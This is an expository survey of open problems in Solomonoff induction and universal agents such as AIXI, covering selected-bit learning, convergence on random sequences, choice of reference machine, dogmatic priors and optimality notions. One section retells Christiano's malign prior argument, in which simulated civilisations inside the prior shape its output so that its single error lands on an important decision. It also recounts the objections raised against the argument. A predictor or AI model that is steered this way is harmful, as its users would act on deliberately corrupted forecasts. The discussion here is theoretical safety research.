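Schurz answers Hume in two steps. First, the mathematical guarantee justifies meta-induction without appeal to experience. Second, ordinary induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as fortune-telling, so meta-induction supports continuing to use it. The argument is not circular, because the guarantee does not assume that the future resembles the past. However, the argument is weaker than what Hume asked for, because it shows only that one cannot do much better with the methods at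 hand, not that the predictions will be right.

Meta-induction doesn't settle the grue puzzle either. A forecaster who expects green emeralds forever and one who expects blue ones from 2051 have identical records today, so meta-induction leaves the ratio of their weights at its initial value, as Solomonoff induction does.

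## Can Solomonoff induction learn patterns that cover only part of the data?

In some binary sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Such a sequence might begin 11 00 00 11 00 11 11. A child soon notices the pattern. Hutter included this case as item 4g in his 2009 list of open problems because nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would learn the pattern too.

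Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not settle the question, because it assumes that a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses and each even bit copies the odd bit before it, such a distribution exists, and with probability one M learns to predict the even bits. But the odd bits may come from a source that no computable distribution describes, and then the theorem does not apply.

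The bound on log loss holds for every sequence, but it limits only the total. A simple predictor that gives each odd bit probability 1/2 and each copy probability 1 has a log loss of 1,000 on the first 2,000 bits, all of it at odd positions, so M's loss is at most 1,000 plus a constant. If a partial regularity in the odd bits reduces M's loss there to 700, the bound still allows a loss of 300 at the even positions, where the child's loss is almost zero.

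Supervised learning has the same form. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a program that learns to read characters from a sequence of images, each followed by its correct label. A fairly simple rule probably maps each image to its label, but the images may not come from any computable distribution. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and the same issue arises there.

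### Normalised M learns the pattern

Lattimore and colleagues describe a partial pattern by a computable function f, which takes the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. In the test case, f abstains before each odd bit and copies the last bit before each even one. The function must be total, meaning it halts on every finite string. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all are correct, then the probability that the normalised M gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the steps where f predicts. The theorem places no condition on the other bits and holds for every reference machine.

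The proof compares M(x), the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, with m(x), the total weight of only those programs that print exactly x and then halt. The second quantity equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Let h be the history before a step at which f predicts, b the correct next bit and b′ the wrong one.

1. Take any program that prints h and then b′. A computer can check its output against f and halt at the first disagreement. Since f is right throughout h, the first disagreement is at b′. The result is a program that prints hb′ and halts.
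2. All the weight in M(hb′) therefore reappears in m(hb′), so M(hb′) is at most a constant times m(hb′).
3. Flipping the last bit of a halting program's output takes only a short extra instruction, so m(hb′) and m(hb) differ by at most a constant factor.
4. The normalised M gives the wrong bit the probability M(hb′) / (M(hb) + M(hb′)). By the previous two steps, this is at most a constant times m(hb)/M(hb).
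5. The ratio m/M tends to 0 along every infinite sequence, as Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010. The probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to 0.

The last step is easiest to see for a sequence of ones. Write 1^n for a string of n ones. M(1^n) never falls below a fixed positive number, because one short program prints ones forever. A program that prints n ones and halts must encode n, so m(1^n) is about 2^(−K(n)), which tends to 0. The 2010 result extends this to sequences that no program prints.

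### Without normalisation, M can fail

Lattimore and colleagues also proved that M itself can fail on the test case, because on some sequences it leaks almost all of its probability.

A program can build a string with a large leak from a number n. It starts with the empty string z and runs the approximation of M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one of z's two one-bit continuations has a weight above 2^(−n), the program appends the other bit to z. Each extension discards a continuation with weight above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last one, neither continuation of z has a weight above 2^(−n). But z itself has a much larger weight, at least about 2^(−K(n)), because the program needs only n as input. The two continuations together therefore receive a share of at most about 2^(1 − n + K(n)) of z's weight. Since K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ n, this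 share is at most roughly one in 600,000 for n = 30, ignoring constants.

The proof joins such strings into one infinite sequence on which the leak comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often. It then writes every bit twice. A program that stopped after some bit of the original sequence now corresponds to one that stops halfway through a pair. A fixed share of the weight therefore leaks away just before each of infinitely many even bits, so M's probability for the correct bit does not converge to 1.

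M still ranks the two bits correctly in the long run. The probability of the wrong bit tends to 0, while that of the correct bit stays above a positive constant. Someone who always guesses the more probable bit therefore eventually stops making mistakes at the even positions. But M's log loss at these positions grows without limit, so the leak keeps causing losses for anyone who bets according to M's probabilities.

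This result surprised the researchers because earlier theorems about prediction had not depended on normalisation. Most authors had left M unnormalised because it is then lower semicomputable, which is technically convenient. Lower semicomputability gives no advantage for prediction, because the conditional probabilities of both versions are only limit computable.

### Partial functions, speed and noise

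The theorem requires f to halt on every string. Lattimore and colleagues could relax this requirement slightly by letting f run forever on some strings, as long as it halts on every beginning of the actual sequence. For example, a sequence might consist of halting programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. A function that runs each program can predict these output bits, although it would never halt on a sequence that contained a non-halting program.

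They suspected that the theorem fails for partial functions in general. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. A function that runs the nth program and predicts 1 if it halts is right whenever it gives an output. But at the zeros it runs forever, without ever signaling that it makes no prediction. The first step of the proof then fails, because the computer can wait forever for f's output on an earlier bit.

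The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the probabilities of the wrong bit, summed over all steps where f predicts, might be at most a constant times K(f). The copying rule is very simple, so such a bound would guarantee fast learning in the test case.

M's errors can shrink only so fast. Any program that prints the first t − 1 bits can be combined with a description of t and an instruction to print the wrong bit next, so M gives the wrong bit at step t a probability of at least about 2^(−K(t)), as in the raven example. In item 4k, Hutter asked whether a similar bound holds for the normalised M, and conjectured that it does. He was right, because M's two conditional probabilities sum to at most 1, so normalising can only raise them. The lower bound is compatible with the suggested rate, because the numbers 2^(−K(t)) sum to at most 1 over all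 t.

For supervised learning, the theorem's most important gap is noise, because it requires f to match every label. A finite number of wrong labels does no harm, since f can contain a list of exceptions, but the theorem does not apply when random errors affect 1% of the labels. The 2011 paper also left open whether the theorem can be extended to labels that follow a computable probability distribution.

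### Sleeping experts

In learning theory, a sleeping expert is a predictor that is active, or "awake", only at certain times. The function f is a sleeping expert that is never wrong. In *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior* (August 2025), Chiang and Wyeth asked how well universal priors can use sleeping experts that give probabilities and may be wrong.

They proved only a weak property for M. Suppose the data consist of independent segments, each with its own computable distribution. Then M's expected extra loss up to any point is at most the complexity of the switching times plus the complexities of the distributions used so far. Later segments do not add to this bound. But the result does not cover the copying rule, which depends on the previous bit.

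Chiang and Wyeth obtained the full property for a version of Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, which also underlies the formal solution to the grain of truth problem. In this version, each expert can use the whole past. On any sequence, the predictor's log loss is at most the sum of each expert's loss while it is awake, plus the complexity of the experts and their schedule. The bound also holds for infinitely many switches if the schedule is simple.

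This bound handles noise in the test case. Suppose the expert for the even bits is a noisy copying rule and the expert for the odd bits is the universal predictor itself. The losses at the odd positions then cancel from both sides of the inequality. At the even positions, the universal predictor loses at most a constant more than the copying rule, however irregular the odd bits are.

The same argument does not work for M. It would need a hypothesis that uses M's conditional probabilities at odd positions and the copying rule at even ones. M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, so this hybrid may not be in M's class. Chiang and Wyeth did not prove that M lacks the full property, but they interpret the 2011 negative result as a sign that M cannot handle infinitely many switches.

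### Data without a natural order

Often the learner knows in advance which part of the data it has to predict. Solomonoff extended his theory to this case, in which the data are pairs of a question Q and an answer A, and the order of the pairs carries no information. Each hypothesis O is a rule that gives the probability of an answer to a given question. The universal mixture is

ξ(A₁…Aₙ | Q₁…Qₙ) = Σ w(O) · O(A₁ | Q₁) · … · O(Aₙ | Qₙ), where the sum runs over the rules O.

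No hypothesis models how the questions are generated, so they can be completely irregular. As with any Bayes mixture, the log loss on the answers exceeds that of any rule O by at most −log w(O). If the best rule for labelling images has a weight of 2^(−20), the total extra loss over the whole future is at most 20 bits, whatever the images are. The labels can be noisy, because O gives probabilities.

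This solves the supervised version of the problem more completely than the theorem on selected bits does, but someone must first divide the data into questions and answers. The normalised M takes one undivided stream and learns by itself which bits are predictable.

Solomonoff also treated unordered sets of strings, such as a collection of sentences from one language. The formula is the same without the questions. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over strings, and the set's probability under a hypothesis is the product of the strings' probabilities, so their order doesn't matter.

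Statistical methods that work offline, on a complete data set of known size, raise a related difficulty. Such a method supplies a separate distribution qₙ for each size n, and these distributions may be inconsistent with one another. For example, if q₁ gives the string 0 a probability of 1/4 and q₂ gives the string 00 a probability of 1/2, then the probability of a second 0 would be q₂(00)/q₁(0) = 2. An online predictor, which receives the data one symbol at a time, needs a single consistent distribution.

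One remedy is to normalise the ratios at every step, as with M. Another is to extend each qₙ to longer sequences in some fixed way and mix them all with weights 1/(n(n + 1)). At size n, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of qₙ by at most log₂(n(n + 1)), which is about 20 bits for n = 1,000. But to predict an early symbol, the mixture has to sum qₙ over all possible continuations of the data, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Hutter analysed such conversions in 2014, including how much computation a good online predictor needs.

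### Random sequences on which M fails

Even when a computable distribution μ generates the data, the convergence theorem allows M to fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. For example, a fair coin could come up heads forever, and M would then predict heads with near certainty instead of probability 1/2. This exception is harmless because the sequence doesn't look random. A stronger theorem would guarantee that M converges on every sequence that looks random.

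In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined random sequences precisely. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every computable statistical test, such as the test that half of the coin flips are heads in the long run. Leonid Levin later found an equivalent definition using M, which requires the ratio M(x)/μ(x) to stay below some fixed number for all beginnings x of the sequence. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that for some universal priors M, the predictions of M fail to converge to those of μ on some Martin-Löf random sequences. Convergence on all of them had seemed natural because M itself defines this kind of randomness, and a standard textbook contained a proof of it that had an error.

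*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) gives a short version of the counterexample. It treats an infinite binary sequence as the digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let α be a number whose digits are random but which a program can approximate from below, such as the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The hypothesis Q spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below α, and it is lower semicomputable because α is.

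Suppose that the data are the digits of α. Wherever the next digit is 0, a 1 would make the number larger than α, so Q predicts 0 with certainty. The correct probability for a fair coin is 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik calculated that a universal prior with 8/9 of its weight on a hypothesis like Q gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 at every place where α has a 0 followed by a 1, which is about a quarter of all steps.

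Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that every universal Bayes mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence, whatever its weights. The failure therefore does not depend on a contrived-looking prior with so much weight on one strange hypothesis. They left open whether a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture could converge on all such sequences. Their proofs concern coin flips, but Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended the original counterexample and one of Lattimore and Hutter's arguments to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition.

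The exceptions are rare even among random sequences. Lattimore and Hutter cite a theorem by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal prior converges on all sequences that remain random when the tests can use a device that solves the halting problem. The number α fails such tests because the device can compute it. The exceptions also depend on M being incomputable, since a computable mixture that gives μ a positive weight converges on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) characterises Martin-Löf randomness in terms of how the predictions of computable distributions merge.

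### Predictors that converge on every random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik also found predictors without these exceptions. One is D, a mixture of only the computable probability distributions. These distributions do not leak, so normalising D only multiplies it by a constant, as Leike points out for mixtures of this kind. Another is W, which also includes some hypotheses that leak, all of which give probability 0 to all sufficiently long strings. Each of these extra hypotheses is ruled out once there is enough data, and including them makes W lower semicomputable, which D is not.

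Both predictors converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but the guarantees are poor. The bound on D's total error grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of μ, so for a μ of 10 bits it is around 2^1,024. Hutter and Muchnik found no convergence rate for W.

Milovanov replaced the mixture with a single hypothesis. For data x, his method chooses the computable distribution Q with the smallest value of

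3K(Q) − log Q(x)

and uses Q to predict the next bit. One K(Q) together with −log Q(x) is the length of a two-part description of the data, which first states the hypothesis and then encodes x with its help. The remaining 2K(Q) is an extra penalty for complex hypotheses.

On a sequence that is random for the true distribution μ, the score of μ stays within a constant of the best possible description length. Very complex hypotheses cannot beat that score, so only finitely many candidates remain. If the sequence is not random for one of these candidates, that candidate's score falls further and further behind that of μ. The predictions of the other candidates converge to those of μ, by a theorem Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987.

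The expected total squared error of this method is at most a constant times K(μ) · 2^(1.5K(μ)). For a source with K(μ) = 10 bits, this bound is about 330,000 times the constant, compared with 10 times a constant for M. The bound is large because the method might switch between exponentially many hypotheses before it settles. Milovanov knew of no sequence on which this happens, so the true error may be much smaller.

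All these methods are incomputable, but some are harder to approximate than others. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that D is not even limit computable. Wyeth proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026) that another mixture of exactly the computable distributions is limit computable. He worked out the algorithm with Ebtekar and Hutter, and the AI model Fable checked his write-up.

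No program can determine which other programs compute a probability distribution, so Wyeth's algorithm assigns a distribution to every program. It reads the program's output as a growing list of constraints on the probabilities of strings, and stops reading if the constraints contradict one another. At each stage, it uses a fixed rule to pick a distribution that satisfies the constraints read so far. If the program computes a distribution, the algorithm converges to it. If not, the program yields only finitely many usable constraints, and the algorithm settles on some other computable distribution. The mixture of all the resulting distributions has no leak and gives every computable distribution a positive weight.

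The result does not refute the conjecture about D itself, because Wyeth's weights differ from Hutter and Muchnik's. Their proof of convergence on all random sequences also uses their weights, and Wyeth leaves adapting his algorithm to those weights as an exercise. Still, his mixture is directly relevant to AIXI Labs' question of whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction. It is a proper probability distribution, and its predictions are no harder to approximate than M's.

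Sterkenburg's remark that a plain mixture of computable distributions would do just as well as M is correct for data from a computable source, but not for every sequence. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a sequence on which M's log loss after n bits is lower than D's by at least about √n − log₂ n. After a million bits, the difference is at least about 980 bits, and it continues to grow. This sequence is not random for any computable distribution, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover it, just as it does not cover the test case with irregular odd bits.

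## Is there a best universal prior?

The bounds in the previous sections hold on every reference machine, up to a constant that depends on the machine. The constant comes from the invariance theorem. Suppose that a universal machine U behaves exactly like another machine V once it has read a certain string of bits, which acts as an interpreter for V's language. Write K_U(V) for the length of the shortest such string. Putting the string in front of a program for V gives a program for U, so for every x

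K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V)

The last term does not depend on x, so it hardly matters for very long strings, but for any one string it can outweigh everything else. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine has no short program for s and gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A rigged machine prints s if its first input bit is 0, and passes the rest of its input to the ordinary machine if that bit is 1. The rigged machine is universal, because it can run every program for the ordinary machine with one extra bit added, yet it gives s a probability above 1/2. The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one.

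Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed finite length. Invariance therefore constrains universal priors only in the long run.

### Müller's random walk

Hutter ranked the search for natural machines as the hardest problem on his list. Müller's attempt starts from the fact that, in his example, the rigged machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, but the reverse is difficult. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

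To make this precise, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After reading a bit, the machine often behaves like a different one. The rigged machine, for instance, behaves like the ordinary one after reading a 1. This defines a random walk from machine to machine, excluding bits that lead to a non-universal machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be natural weights. Averaging the universal priors of all machines with these weights would give a prior that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

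Müller proved that no such shares exist. He built a machine that reads its input in blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into a slightly altered copy of itself that waits for the next block. Block i consists only of zeros with probability 2^(−i), so the chance that this never happens is

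(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.29.

With at least this probability, the walk keeps moving to new copies and never returns. Since it can reach this trap from every universal machine, the long-run fraction of time it spends at any given machine is zero. Müller compared the construction to a computer virus.

The walk settles down on some smaller sets of machines, such as machines that reset to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also showed that no set can be uniquely natural. If a computable rule that permutes the strings is applied to the output of every machine in such a set, the new set also has stable shares, but the strings have exchanged probabilities. He interprets the permutation as a renaming of the objects that the strings describe. For example, a physicist who encodes the state of a gas can write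 either the positions or the velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail.

This conclusion depends on treating all computable renamings as equally legitimate. Exchanging a million zeros with the random string s is computable, but the instruction takes about a million bits to state on an ordinary machine. Rejecting such a renaming as too complex already relies on a measure of complexity, and hence on a machine. Müller's result doesn't rule out arguments that some machines are more natural than others, but those arguments need a premise from outside the mathematics of imitation. The philosopher Pruss (2026) would like a language that "cuts nature exactly at the joints", but points out that we don't know it.

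### A prior that the agent never unlearns

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so even if its prior is bad, the hypotheses that failed lose weight. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

Their dogmatic prior starts from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any universal mixture ξ of environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do values, which are weighted averages of future rewards. An environment ν behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. For a small positive number ε, the new prior is

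ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Because ξ′ includes ξ, it still gives every computable environment a positive weight and is therefore universal.

Suppose that the agent has two actions, "stay" and "go", that π always stays, and that ε = 0.05. In the actual world, staying yields 0.1 at every step and going yields 0.9. Suppose also that ξ happens to estimate both values correctly, so an AIXI that used ξ would go. Under ξ′ the calculation is different:

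| Hypothesis | Relative weight | Value of "stay" | Value of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν (hell after any departure) | 0.952 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ξ | 0.048 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mixture ξ′ | | 0.1 | 0.043 |

The agent stays and receives 0.1. Since ν and ξ gave this percept the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the agent faces the same calculation a million steps later. A single "go" would refute ν, which allows no reward above 0 after a departure, but the agent never has a reason to try it.

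For any policy π, the value of departing from π is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above ε. With discounting, we can choose ε small enough that AIXI follows π through the steps that carry nearly all the discount weight. AIXI's value in every environment is then arbitrarily close to π's.

The same prior is harmless for prediction. While the agent stays, ξ′ gives each history (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so in the example its log loss over the whole future exceeds that of ξ by only 0.93 bits. AIXI also correctly forecasts the results of its own policy, expecting 0.1 and getting 0.1, and is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

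Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that counts only the next reward is not affected, because it ignores the later rewards it would lose in hell. The construction works against Bayesian agents in general. One exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead over time, in environments where it can always return to any earlier state.

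The indifference prior is another construction, for an agent that counts rewards only up to step m. Every program on the new machine begins with a key of m bits. If the agent's actions are 0 and 1, the machine flips the kth action whenever the kth bit of the key is 1. With a random key, the simulated world receives random actions whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer.

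### What happens to AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed the quantity that AIXI maximises, average value under the universal prior, as a measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter showed that the scores depend almost entirely on the reference machine:

- An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on a test that uses another universal prior.
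- A rigged test can fail any given AIXI. Put 99% of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior gives it almost the highest possible score.

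Even on a fixed test, a computable policy can score almost as well as AIXI. It can look up AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and then repeat one action forever, because discounting gives later rewards little weight.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Take the policy of always doing nothing, and suppose another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must first choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption.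 The same proof works for any policy, even an incomputable one, because the environment needs to contain only a finite history and one action.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An agent must explore more than AIXI does to meet the optimality criteria that don't depend on this choice.

### Early experience and background knowledge

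One reply is to train the agent before it acts on its own. If a teacher makes the agent in the example go once, the reward of 0.9 eliminates ν. But the theorem covers every computable policy, including one that takes the teacher's actions for a thousand steps and then does nothing. Under the corresponding dogmatic prior, the agent expects to enter hell only if it departs from inaction after the lessons end, so the lessons provide no evidence against this belief. Training can therefore correct many bad priors, but no fixed course of training corrects all of them.

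If each environment ν had a weight of about 2^(−K(ν | h)) after a long history h, environments that are simple given h would have high weights, and the history could take over the role of the reference machine. Hutter pointed out in 2009 that Bayes' rule does not produce these weights from the prior weights 2^(−K(ν)), and he considered it highly important to recover the property in some form. He suggested that it might hold if essentially equal environments were grouped together.

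Another proposal is to admit only machines that have short interpreters to and from a chosen reference machine. This excludes Müller's rigged machine and, for long lifetimes, the indifference prior, whose machine may need up to m bits to imitate the ordinary one. But it does not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.05 needs at most 5 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs little more than descriptions of itself, ε and the policy π, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. Someone must also choose the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out.

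Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs a bias that no data can supply. Their example is an unknown function f from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 if we keep only the remainder after division by 19. The functions that fit are divided equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Experience with earlier functions cannot determine which value to predict, because learning which functions to expect is another learning problem of the same kind.

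They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning how easily an observer can obtain a predictor. The observer's "information vantage point" is a fixed machine U with an extra tape q, called an oracle, holding all the information the observer already has, such as a snapshot of the web. M^q is the universal prior of this machine. A short program can then use the whole text of *Hamlet* by pointing to its place on the tape. It can also fetch an interpreter for a better programming language, so the choice of U matters less.

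Write L for total log loss and let p be the code of any rival predictor. Their main theorem is

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ log ( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ) + constant

where M^(p,q) is the universal prior of a machine that can read both p and q. The logarithm on the right measures how much information about x is in p but not in q. The proof is short. A machine that can read p can also run it, so M^p(x) is at least a constant times the probability that p gives to x. Access to q as well lowers this by at most another constant factor. Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

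If p contains a billion bits of random noise unrelated to the data, the older bound K(p) is about a billion bits, but the new bound stays small. A predictor that beats M^q by 1,000 bits must contain about 1,000 more bits of information about the data, such as some of the answers.

This is the best available account of how background knowledge should enter the prior, but it does not single out one prior. The constants still depend on U, and the length of a pointer depends on how the information on the tape is arranged. The theorem also covers only log loss on the sequence that occurs. The dogmatic prior in the example has less than one bit more log loss than ξ, so the bound does not rule out that prior for an agent.

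### Could simulated agents manipulate the prior?

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", because some of its hypotheses contain agents who deliberately influence its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use that would be vulnerable to this influence. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then give an answer, and others use the universal prior to predict that answer in advance and act on the prediction.

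Christiano retold the argument as a story in the discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*:

1. A short program simulates a universe with simple laws for long enough that an advanced civilisation develops.
2. The civilisation discovers that its physics is a very simple program on a kind of machine that others might use to define a universal prior. It concludes that it may exist only as a hypothesis in someone's predictor.
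3. It studies which predictors inform important decisions and what data they receive.
4. It manipulates its world so that the program prints such data correctly, followed by a continuation that serves the civilisation's own aims.

The malign program competes with a benign one that simulates our world and reads off the bits recorded by a particular camera. Suppose that both programs need the same number of bits to specify the physics, and that the benign one needs another 60 to find and read the camera. The malign program might instead need 20 bits to specify an output rule that the civilisation can control, and 30 to specify that the civilisation targets this predictor. It would then have 2^10, or about 1,000, times the weight of the benign program. If there were only a 1% chance that the civilisation made the attempt, that would add about 7 bits, and the malign program would still have more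 weight.

Both programs fit the data equally well until the civilisation changes the output. The false prediction then adds about 10 bits of log loss and eliminates the malign program. The convergence theorem allows this because it limits the total error but not when it occurs. The one error may therefore affect the most important decision.

A critic in the same discussion objected that the civilisation cannot find out which events in its world the program prints. If the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, there are 3^80 possible rules, and no observation from inside favours one over another. The critic argued that intelligence doesn't help with such a guess and that a rational civilisation would not devote resources to it. Christiano replied that an ordinary camera is no more likely to be connected to the output, and that the civilisation can cover many possible rules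 at once, for example by building a quadrillion cameras or controlling the most energetic events in its universe. He conceded that the camera is easier to find because it comes earlier in history and in a world with less going on, but he thought the effect was small. They disagree about the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and those lengths depend on the reference machine.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, recalls a different doubt. If correct reasoning with the universal prior gives serious weight to simulators, then we should take them seriously too, and their influence is not really an attack. He has since partly changed his mind. A commenter on the post suggested that the problem belongs to decision theory, because an agent that refuses to do what simulators want gives them no reason to interfere. Another participant asked where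 such an agent would get its model of the decision problem, since the prior is supposed to supply that model.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes studying what kinds of civilisations might run simulations and using the results to design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. Banning programs that simulate whole universes would not be enough, because the honest program may also simulate one.

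## In what sense can a universal agent be optimal?

The bounds on prediction errors do not carry over to action, because an agent learns only from what it does, and a single action may leave it in a position it cannot recover from. In 2009 Hutter thought the main difficulty was finding a strong notion of optimality that some agent can still satisfy, rather than proving AIXI optimal.

### Traps and locks

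Hutter's standard example of a trap goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent chooses action 0 or 1, and its first choice fixes its reward forever.

| First action | Reward at every step in world A | Reward at every step in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that knows which world it is in gets a reward of 1 at every step. Without that knowledge it has to guess, and either guess gives it 0 at every step in one of the two worlds. Randomizing doesn't solve this. If the agent picks 0 with probability p, its expected reward per step is p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so it is at most 1/2 in at least one of them. No policy is therefore optimal in both worlds, even though both have very short programs.

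The same paper also gives an example without a trap, which works like a combination lock. One action yields a reward of 1 and all others yield 0. If the correct action is a 20-bit code, there are about a million candidates, and in the worst case any agent fails about a million times. A predictor would see the code after its first mistake. In general, a predictor's total error is at most proportional to K(μ), but any bound on an agent's errors that depends only on K(μ) must be roughly 2^K(μ) or higher.

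To choose well, an agent also needs correct predictions for the actions it rejects, but it may never learn them from experience. Dogmatic priors rely on this further difficulty.

### Optimality relative to a prior

AIXI is Bayes optimal, which means that no policy has a higher average value under AIXI's own mixture. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter compares this with bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. Many statisticians call a gambler optimal if he maximises expected reward under a uniform prior. If we accept the same standard for AIXI, it needs no further proof of optimality, and theorems are needed only to measure how much it loses by not knowing its environment. However, Bayes optimality is relative to the prior, so it is a weak justification for AIXI if the prior is poorly chosen.

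AIXI is Pareto optimal because a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a higher weighted average than AIXI's, which is impossible. Hutter also proved a "balanced" version in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If a policy does worse than AIXI only in environment λ, its gain in any other environment η is at most w(λ)/w(η) times its loss in λ. For example, if λ has weight 1/4 and η has weight 1/64, a loss of 0.01 in λ allows a gain of at most 0.16 in η. The balanced version again depends on the weights, and ordinary Pareto optimality is trivial in the class of all computable environments, where Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal.

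The same 2002 paper contains a more useful result. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every one of them. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class. The argument is again about weighted averages. Call the difference between the best possible value and a policy's value its shortfall. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest weighted total shortfall, so

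w(ν) · (its shortfall in ν) ≤ weighted total shortfall of any other policy.

If some policy's shortfall per step vanishes in every environment, the right-hand side vanishes, so the left-hand side must too. The theorem covers bandits, repeated games, prediction problems and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. It does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because that class contains worlds A and B, and so no policy is self-optimising for it.

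### Optimal from here on

A weaker demand is that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it happens to be. After each history, take the best value that any policy could still achieve and subtract the value of the agent's policy. The discounting is rescaled so that both values lie between 0 and 1. There are three common requirements on this gap in every environment of the class:

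- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap tends to 0 with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap tends to 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the gaps over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability one.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference with a simple case in which one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least 0.1 at each of these steps. The gap therefore does not tend to 0, although its average does. If the agent instead pulls the bad lever at step t with probability 1/t, it still does so infinitely often, but the gap at step t is at most 1/t because the value averages over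 the agent's random choices. Randomness thus allows an agent to explore forever while its gap tends to 0.

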